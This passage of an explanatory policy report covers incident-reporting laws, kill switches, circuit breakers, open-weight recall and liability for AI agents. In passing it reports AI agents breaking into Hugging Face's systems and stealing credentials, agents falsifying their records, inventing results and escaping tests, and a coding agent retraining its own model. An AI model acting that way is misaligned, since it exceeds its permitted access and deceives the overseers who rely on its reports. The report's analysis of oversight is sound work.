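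| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, with a final report later | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | National authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | National cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |

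The deadlines differ mainly because the reports have different uses. A security hole in a popular product may put other customers at risk within hours, so the first warning can be short and incomplete. A report on an AI system that injured a patient needs some investigation before it is useful.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect until the rules for those systems start to apply, in December 2027 or August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out a July 2026 amendment under which some providers report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. These providers include many companies that develop both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office must pass the information on promptly.

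A deployer, such as a hospital, may notice an incident before the provider does. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that if the deployer can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes on the provider's duty to report. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which may include a recall or a sales ban, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

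Legal definitions written for human attackers may fit agents badly. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report an exploited vulnerability refers to a "malicious actor". Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, so a manufacturer might argue that the duty doesn't cover a vulnerability that only such agents had exploited. The Act's other trigger, a severe incident, would probably still apply. SB 53's triggers are harder to meet, because most of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no one has reported any from the attack on Hugging Face. Its clause on deception might cover agents that falsify their records, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether such laws apply to a company's internal tests at all.

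### What a deadline is for

Suppose an AI company's agent breaks into a government health portal in June. It does little damage, and the company doesn't tell the government until September.

The delay still matters because for about three months the portal's operators don't know about the breach and can't respond to it. With early notice, the owner of a breached system can fix the vulnerability before anyone else uses it, replace stolen passwords, warn the people whose data was exposed and save its own logs. If a portal deleted its access records after 60 days, a report after 90 would leave investigators with only the other company's account of what happened.

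Hugging Face did not have to wait that long, because OpenAI told it on the same day OpenAI found the connection. By then Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials. The break-in had begun nine days earlier, but OpenAI would have met even a 24-hour deadline, because all three laws count from when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. A company that monitors badly discovers less and has less to report, so a reporting deadline needs a duty to monitor alongside it.

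The laws also require companies to report mainly to regulators, though the owner of the breached system often needs the information most. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users of their products, but Hugging Face was a third party whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered. A simple rule would require a company that discovers its agent has entered an outside system to tell the system's owner within a day. No one would need to assess the harm first.

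### Drift that has not yet caused harm

Most of these triggers would miss an agent whose behavior gradually gets worse. The purchasing agents could send 23% of their orders to new suppliers without injuring anyone or revealing a security hole, and they aren't high-risk systems. The Cyber Resilience Act covers some events before harm occurs, since a severe incident includes one that is capable of compromising important data, but a gradual change in what an agent buys is not a security incident.

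High-risk systems are better covered. Article 72 requires monitoring whether or not anything has gone wrong, and Article 20 requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate at once and inform the authorities. Both could apply to a recruitment agent that had started to rank people with career breaks lower, even before any rejected applicant complained. But the provider still has to notice the change, and one that recalculates its baseline every month may miss it in good faith.

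Waiting for a serious incident lets harm accumulate, even when the harm to each person is modest. In the loan example, the drift would have caused about seven minority applicants to be refused before the gap reached 25 points. None of them could have known from a single refusal that anything had changed.

Regulators could instead require a report when a system leaves its operating envelope, the range of conditions and behaviour for which it was assessed. They couldn't ask for every alert, because one company might send 1,000 a day. A workable rule might require companies to report any alarm against the fixed baseline that they still can't explain after seven days, and to summarise smaller deviations every three months. The regulator would have to approve the baseline and the alarm threshold along with the original assessment, because companies could otherwise avoid reports by choosing loose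 ones.

Collecting cases that fall short of disaster is practical on a small scale. METR has collected 44 cases of agents from large AI companies inventing results, escaping from tests or doing things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The 44 cases can't show how common the behaviour is, since nobody knows how many incidents companies missed or kept private, or how many agents ran without trouble. A reporting duty would help most with the missed and private incidents if it also required companies to state how many agents they were running and how many they monitored.

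## Stopping and reversing software that runs on many machines

A company can respond to an alarm in four ways: pause new actions, isolate one instance, shut down every instance, or roll the software back to an earlier version. People often call any of these a kill switch, but they are different actions, and choosing the wrong one can increase the damage, as the American trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

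### Four ways to stop

Suppose the 1,000 purchasing agents have moved to version 4.4, and it pays some invoices twice.

| Action | Who can do it | What they must reach | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new payments | On-call staff, the bank or an automatic limit | The interface between the agents and the payment system | Payments already sent, half-finished orders and the fault itself |
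| Isolate one agent by cutting its connections and credentials | Whoever runs its machine or issues its credentials | One machine or one set of credentials | The agent's memory, which is useful evidence, and any data it has copied elsewhere |
| Shut down all 1,000 agents | Whoever runs the machines, or the supplier if it hosts the model | Every machine, or something that all the agents need | Sent payments, copied data and stored memory, but unsaved work may be lost |
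| Roll back to version 4.3 | Whoever can install software on the machines | Every machine, and a saved copy of version 4.3 | Sent payments, copied data and any notes written under version 4.4 |

None of these actions recovers money, so the company still has to ask its suppliers for refunds. If an agent has emailed a file to a stranger, the stranger will still have it. A rollback that doesn't restore the agents' memory can also leave their behaviour altered, as Tallam's experiment suggested.

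Pausing the software is usually the best first step because staff can do it without knowing what went wrong, and can easily undo it. But a pause that blocks every action can do harm. For example, an agent may have ordered the same part from two suppliers so that it could cancel the slower order, and a complete pause would leave the company with both. It would be better to block payments and new orders but allow cancellations. Engineers have to decide before an emergency whether a pause should block each kind of action the agents can take.

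Shutting down every instance is difficult if staff have to reach each machine separately. If the software runs on 1,000 machines and each has an independent 99% chance of receiving the shutdown command, about ten instances will keep running. The chance of stopping all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Permissions that expire are more reliable. If an agent's credentials last five minutes and a central server has to renew them, staff can stop the renewals. Even an agent on a machine nobody can reach then loses access to the bank within five minutes. But a fault in the server also stops agents that are working properly.

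### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight's staff installed new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what happened in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure developed in four steps:

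1. The servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
2. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg.
3. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
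4. On 1 August, orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that they were already complete.

Knight had released the code in stages, beginning on 27 July, but the orders that triggered the fault didn't arrive until the programme started. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

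When the unintended trading began, Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still had the flag, and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The old code had been harmless in July because no orders used the flag, but it was dangerous when Knight's staff restored it because orders now did. Before rolling back an update, engineers therefore need to check whether other programs, settings or stored data have changed to match it. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without these checks, but the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do so.

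In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. After the router was stopped, Knight still held $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, which it would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, those with the most extreme price movements.

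An automatic limit would have helped much more than a faster diagnosis. The account that collected the unintended trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the router. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

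### Stops that need no diagnosis

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount, whatever the cause. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 provides some evidence that such a halt can work.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the regulators' account of what triggered the crash. An investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are contracts based on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. High-speed traders then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

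The Chicago exchange's computers eventually paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Nobody could have found the cause of the fall in five seconds, so if the pause led to the recovery, it did so without a diagnosis. We can't know whether the price would have recovered then anyway.

Most individual shares had no such pause. Some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. They could do this because they had records of both sides of every trade and authority over both parties. A company usually lacks such records and authority when its agent has paid a stranger.

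In June 2010, regulators approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. On 31 May 2012, they approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. It prevents absurd trades, which is much better than cancelling them afterwards. Trades must stay within a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes.

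### When the stops caused more stops

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, these price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts on American exchanges. Many involved exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. SEC economists found that 302 of the 1,569 ETFs trading that morning had at least one halt.

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than those shares and sell it when it is more expensive. That morning, nearly half of the shares held by ETFs did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes the delays to safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off. Without prices for those shares, traders couldn't tell what the ETFs were worth. ETF prices fell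 quickly, and the bands halted trading in the ETFs as well.

The exchanges also responded at different times and in different ways, which made the problems worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). They later agreed on more consistent procedures.

The SEC economists found that a fund's size, usual trading volume and past volatility didn't predict whether it would pause. A model using four other measurements, including sudden jumps in volume, perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't. But the economists fitted the model after the event, and four measurements can easily separate 20 cases by luck, so the result is weak evidence that pauses can be predicted.

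Stopping one program can deprive others of information they need. If a company halts the agent that checks prices, its purchasing agents might keep ordering based on yesterday's prices. Engineers should test what happens to the rest of a system when each part stops.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in an index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day (Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies [BOFIT], 2016).

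The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. The second time, trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened, and the first halt took up 15 minutes of that, so investors had less than 15 minutes to trade that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts and investors thought the thresholds were too low and too close together.

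Many people blamed the magnet effect, whose theory the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out in 1994. Traders who expect a halt sell early because they might be unable to sell later, and if many do this, the price falls to the threshold that triggers the halt.

Some evidence supports the effect. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by David Cho and colleagues found that share prices rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. The United States had an experience similar to China's on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones share index halted trading for half an hour. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the index reached the second threshold, at 550 points, which closed the market. The two thresholds were less than 3 percentage points apart.

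These cases are hard to interpret because a market that has just fallen 5% may well fall another 2% without a breaker. An analysis of trading during the four days China's breaker was in force found no magnet effect. The Shanghai index rose by about 2% on the first day after the breaker was suspended, but it lost more than a fifth of its value over the whole month, so investors had other reasons to sell.

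Wider gaps between thresholds seem to help. The American thresholds are now 7%, 13% and 20%. On 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 triggered the first and closed down 12%, without reaching the second. The magnet effect is probably real in some markets, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused China's halts. The case against setting two thresholds close together is stronger, because ordinary selling can carry the price from one to the other within minutes.

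Pauses also have a drawback even without a magnet effect. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) that pauses on the American exchange Nasdaq interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that prices became more volatile afterwards.

Software agents, too, could produce a magnet effect if they can predict when a limit will be reached. For example, if purchasing agents detect that a shared budget will soon run out, each may order early to get its share. Giving each agent its own limit removes this incentive.

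### Kill functions for trading programs

EU law requires firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality". Under rules from 2017, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one algorithm without stopping the others. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or always be able to contact someone who does. Trading venues must also have a kill function, so they can cancel a firm's orders if the firm can't.

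The duty covers only unexecuted orders, so it is closer to a pause than a reversal. It would have helped Knight only a little, because most of the damage came from orders that had already become trades. Cancelling orders can even leave a firm more exposed. If a firm has just bought $10 million of shares and has an order waiting to sell them, the kill function cancels the sale and the firm still owns the shares.

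The rule is practical because trading firms send their orders through a limited number of venues, and each venue records which firm sent each order. An AI agent on the open internet may deal with thousands of websites that keep no such record. A regulator could require a similar function for an agent's payments, since those go through banks, but this would be much harder for emails or files.

### The attack on The DAO

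A smart contract is a blockchain program that runs automatically when someone calls it. Often none of the operators who run copies of it can change its code.

The DAO was an investment fund written as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016, it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. On 17 June, an attacker began to drain it through a mistake in how it paid out money. In simplified form, the contract did three things when an investor withdrew:

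1. It looked up the investor's balance.
2. It sent the money.
3. It set the balance to zero.

On Ethereum, sending money to a smart contract can make that contract's code run. The attacker's contract responded to each payment by requesting another before The DAO had deducted the first from the attacker's balance. With a balance of 100 ether, 20 requests in a row would produce 2,000 ether. Deducting each payment before sending it would have prevented this.

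The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. Nobody could pause The DAO or install a fix. But its rules prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave the people who ran Ethereum time to respond.

The developers first planned to isolate the money by having operators install software that refused any transaction involving it. Researchers then found that attackers could use it to overload the network, so the developers abandoned the plan. On 20 July, most operators instead installed a change that moved The DAO's ether into a new contract, from which investors could withdraw their money. This left everyone else's transactions in place, so it did much less damage than returning the whole blockchain to its state before the attack would have done.

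Some operators refused to install the change because they thought nobody should alter the results of a contract. They continued running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money. This split is called a fork. Software with many independent owners has no central authority to order a reversal, so a disputed reversal can leave two incompatible systems.

The fork depended on unusual conditions. The stolen money was easy to identify and stuck in one place, and Ethereum was a year old, with a fairly small community. In an accident in November 2017, someone took control of shared code used by hundreds of digital wallets made by the company Parity, then triggered its self-destruct function, which permanently locked more than 500,000 ether. Operators did not fork Ethereum to recover it. The accident also showed that a kill function is a hazard if the wrong person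 can use it.

### Contracts that someone can change

Developers can give a smart contract an operator by splitting it into two parts. Users send requests to a fixed contract, which stores their balances and the address of a second contract that contains the working code. To correct a mistake, the developers publish a replacement for the second contract and update the address. Users keep their balances and continue to use the first contract. Many contracts also have a pause function that blocks new requests.

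Whoever holds the key to such a contract can also steal from it, by replacing the working code with code that sends them the money. Developers often reduce this risk by requiring several people to sign each change, for example five out of nine. They can also make each change wait two days, so that users can inspect it and withdraw their money first. But an attacker can empty a contract in minutes, so two days is too long to wait for an emergency fix.

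A sensible compromise is to let a few people pause a contract immediately but require more signatures and a delay to change it. The worst they can do with the pause alone is make the contract unavailable for a while. Withdrawals need separate treatment, because blocking them may stop a thief but also traps honest users' money.

Some developers give up their keys so that nobody can alter or stop the contract. This choice mattered in the American court ruling on Tornado Cash, a program that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace.

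### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires some smart contracts to have a way to be stopped. It covers those that carry out agreements to share data, such as one that gives an insurer access to a lorry's mileage records when the insurer pays. Such a contract must have a way to stop transactions from continuing, and internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it. If someone shuts it down, it must be possible to archive its records and code.

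Article 36 of the EU Data Act places this duty on the vendor of a smart contract or, if there is no vendor, on a business that deploys the contract for others. These businesses assess their own compliance, according to Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act*. Contracts that a company develops only for internal use are exempt, according to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX. Article 36 also wouldn't have covered an investment fund like The DAO.

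The same introductory text says that interruption "implies mutual consent" by the parties. This could be a serious weakness in an emergency. If a faulty contract sends one company data it hasn't paid for, that company has little reason to agree to stop it. The parties would do better to agree in advance who may pause the contract and for how long.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36. It argued that terms such as "robustness" were unclear, that no common standards existed, and that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can alter. The Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supported the deletion because it considered the article impracticable. In *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, Benifei (2026) proposed that the European Parliament keep the article. He accepted that the legal uncertainty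 needs attention but argued that deletion would remove minimum safeguards.

The Commission is right that standards are missing, but its technical argument is weaker. An unalterable record prevents people from changing past transactions, but a contract on the same blockchain can still refuse new ones if its developers included a pause function. The conflict is mainly over control, because a pause function gives someone power over a contract that users may have chosen because nobody had that power. Developers also can't add a pause function to an existing contract that they have no means of changing.

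Article 36 was still in force in early December 2026. The proposal to delete it is in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI part that became law in July. The Council of the EU's compromise draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the deletion. The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole data package on 21 October, but negotiations can't start until Parliament agrees on its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027.

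### Why nobody can recall open weights

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could withdraw the model responsible because it controlled the weights. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the original file and publish a corrected version, but neither step affects the copies people already have.

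Recalls of physical products are also incomplete, but a manufacturer that recovers 99% of 10,000 dangerous heaters has removed most of the danger, because the remaining 100 can't multiply. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it, any one of the 100 remaining copies can be copied 10,000 times by the next day.

The smartphone producer that disabled recalled phones in 2017 also had the advantage that its phones accepted its updates. A developer could seek similar control over a model by supplying it with software that regularly checks whether it still has permission to run. However, users can run the same weights with other software that lacks this check. If a licence lets the developer withdraw permission, the developer can enforce that only against people it can find and take to court.

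Withdrawing a model can still reduce its use. Many people use open models through large hosting companies, which can remove a dangerous model from their servers. Most businesses would probably stop using a model after a credible warning. Withdrawal helps most with accidental harm, because well-meaning users have a reason to cooperate. It does little to stop someone who wants the dangerous version. Banks, email providers and cloud companies can block that person's accounts, but a copy on a private computer will keep running.

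The same permanence also benefits careful users. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will suddenly replace or withdraw it. But the developer can't undo publishing the weights, so Renn's advice to proceed in small, reversible steps applies only before publication. The developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still pause or withdraw access, and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears.

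## Who answers for harm when no one controls the whole

People harmed by a program may still want compensation even if nobody can stop the program or undo what it did. In most legal systems, they usually get it by proving fault, which means showing that somebody failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that harm of that kind was foreseeable.

Suppose a family buys a software agent to run their heating. After analyzing their bills, the agent lowers the hot water tank from 60°C to 40°C to save money. Legionella bacteria multiply in the warm water and give the grandmother a serious form of pneumonia. One company wrote the agent, another trained the model inside it, and a third made the boiler. By the time a doctor identifies the infection, the agent has rewritten its notes and the tank is back at 60°C.

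### Foreseeing the harm

The agent's maker will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would learn. Scherer worried that a court might accept this and leave the victim with no one to sue. But the law often requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the way it happened. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

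Whether the maker is liable depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The English Court of Appeal rejected his claim because his employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. The heating agent's maker would describe the harm just as narrowly, as an infection caused by a strange inference from a bill. The broader description "illness from badly set hot water" seems fairer, because the maker gave the agent control of the temperature and plumbers know that lukewarm tanks are dangerous. This argument is weaker for an agent that can do almost any task, because its maker may be able to foresee only that it could cause harm of some kind.

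Foreseeing a harm also isn't enough to prove fault, since the maker may have taken reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a fixed minimum temperature costs €1 per home and an infection costs €500,000, leaving it out is negligent whenever the risk is above 1 in 500,000. A court can reach that conclusion without a good estimate of P. If the only possible precaution is a €10 million testing programme, the estimate matters a great deal, and often nobody can provide one. Fault-based liability therefore works reasonably well for cheap limits that a maker left out, and badly for failures that only expensive testing could have prevented.

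### Several causes and a program that has changed

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the heating case, a better model, a limit in the agent or a boiler that rejected the command might each have prevented the infection. All three companies therefore contributed, but the family still has to find out which was careless, and each company can blame the others.

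The problem is harder when the victim can't tell whose product caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she didn't know which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to claim from several makers according to their market shares, so a company with 20% of the market could owe 20% of the damages. This was fair because the companies had sold essentially the same drug. It would be less fair for agents that have learned different things, because one maker's agents may be much more dangerous than another's.

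The family also has to prove what the agent was like on the day it lowered the temperature. If nobody saved its memory, the best evidence is gone. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by changing who has to prove what.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, removes the need to prove fault. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

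Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's software under its own name. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for its defects. Offering software at no charge doesn't guarantee the exemption. The Austrian developer Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify.

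A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm this behaviour causes. The heating agent's maker therefore can't defend itself just by saying that it didn't expect the agent's behaviour.

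However, the directive keeps a defence that could weaken this rule. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Makers of unpredictable software will want to use this "development risk defence". The family could answer that the defect was the missing minimum temperature, which any engineer could have found, rather than the surprising inference. Once someone has reported another customer's agent lowering a tank's temperature, the maker will also struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered the problem. The defence is more likely to succeed for an obscure fault in the model itself, though courts have yet to decide how it applies to learning systems.

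### Updates and missing updates

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. The European Union directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or when the product lacks an update it needs to stay safe. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so the heating agent's maker would probably answer for what the agent learned months after the sale.

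The directive makes a manufacturer pay for some of the harm that results from not supplying updates, unless their supply or installation was outside its control, but it doesn't itself require anyone to supply them. If the family ignored a safety update, a court could reduce or refuse their compensation. The manufacturer would still owe the full amount if a hacker exploited a security hole that made the agent defective.

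A developer that gives up all means of updating its product might reduce its liability for later defects. But a court could still find that the product was defective from the start because it was sold without any way to correct it.

The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market. The period starts again if someone substantially modifies the product, and the introductory text extends this to changes caused by an AI system's continuous learning. When an agent changes gradually, a court may have trouble deciding on which day the period restarted.

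### Easier proof

The directive helps claimants mainly by making it easier to prove that a product was defective. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage they suffered, or that it obviously malfunctioned.

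The most useful rule for AI covers cases that are excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. The claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. If the evidence showed a 60% chance that the heating agent caused the infection, the family would lose in a country where courts normally require a high degree of probability. Under this rule they could win, unless the maker rebutted the presumption.

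Disclosure covers only evidence the maker has, so a maker that never saved the agent's memory cannot hand it over. If another law required logs, their absence can count against the maker. Otherwise, poor records might spare the maker from disclosing an embarrassing document, but they would also make it harder to rebut a presumption.

Companies complain that nobody knows how courts will apply these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance. The request is reasonable because almost every claim about a large AI model could involve "excessive difficulties".

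### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. The grandmother could claim for her pneumonia, but a company whose purchasing agents paid invoices twice could not claim for the lost money. Neither could applicants who were denied a loan or a job by a drifting agent, because discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own.

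These exclusions matter because agents that shop or invest mostly cause financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. A client could still sue under contract law or try to prove fault, but would face all the difficulties described earlier.

Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have used the directive against OpenAI either. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible when agents cause harm during testing, before they go on sale.

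In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims the product rules don't cover, including some about discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. That reply addresses safety duties better than compensation, because fines under the AI Act don't go to the person who lost a job or a loan.

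### Countries that are late

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many EU countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists only three finished laws as of late summer, in Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, and Slovakia has also finished. But Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* lists Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania as unfinished in its latest update.

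A missed deadline can hurt victims, because under EU law a person can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. But national courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the state for the delay. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively if parliament passes it late.

The finished laws will also differ between countries. According to Reed Smith, Finland plans to continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products, so two families injured by identical agents could get different results. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for when a case is too difficult to prove, although it isn't clear that the directive allows this.

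Software on sale before 9 December mostly stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone years later. A substantial modification after that date can bring it under the new rules, but an ordinary update doesn't.

### When someone else changes the system

An agent often has one provider and the model inside it another, each with its own legal duties, as Nannini and colleagues point out. Responsibility can also move to a customer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

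- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An example is a company that starts using a general writing assistant to screen job applicants.

The new provider takes over the legal duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

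General-purpose AI models have a separate test. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their duties, such as documenting training data, then cover only the modification.

In Irregular's experiment, a coding agent retrained the model it ran on. That retraining would fall far below this threshold. Suppose the original model was trained on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent retrains it on 10 million. For a model of the same size, computing is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about 4 trillion tokens. The agent could retrain the model every night for about 1,100 years before its total computing reached the threshold.

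The threshold sensibly spares thousands of small developers from documenting minor changes, but it is a poor measure of danger because a small amount of training can remove a refusal. Article 25 partly addresses this problem because it has no computing threshold, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it would not cover Irregular's query translator.

The law would cover a recruitment agent that retrained itself. The table shows who would probably be responsible, though the law wasn't written with such an agent in mind.

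| How the agent came to retrain itself | AI Act | Product Liability Directive, if someone is injured |
|---|---|---|
| Its provider planned and assessed the retraining | The provider | The provider |
| Its provider supplied training tools but set no limits | Probably the provider, which may need a new assessment | Probably the provider, because it designed an agent that could do this |
| The deployer added the tools without the provider's agreement | The deployer, if the modification is substantial | The deployer, if the modification is substantial and it then puts the changed agent into service |

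The deployer in the last row might become a provider without knowing it. It may also lack the skill and documents needed to assess the new model. This is a practical reason to prevent agents from installing models without approval.

A company can't shift responsibility to the agent, which has no legal personality and no money. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares in 2022, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. In October 2026, the UK Information Commissioner took the position that an agent's autonomy doesn't excuse poor data protection compliance by the organisation using it.

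### Software without an owner

Courts have more trouble when no company runs the software. Ooki DAO was an organisation whose members voted with digital tokens on how to run a blockchain trading program. The company that created the program transferred control to the members in 2021. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, alleged that the company's founders did this to put the program beyond regulators' reach.

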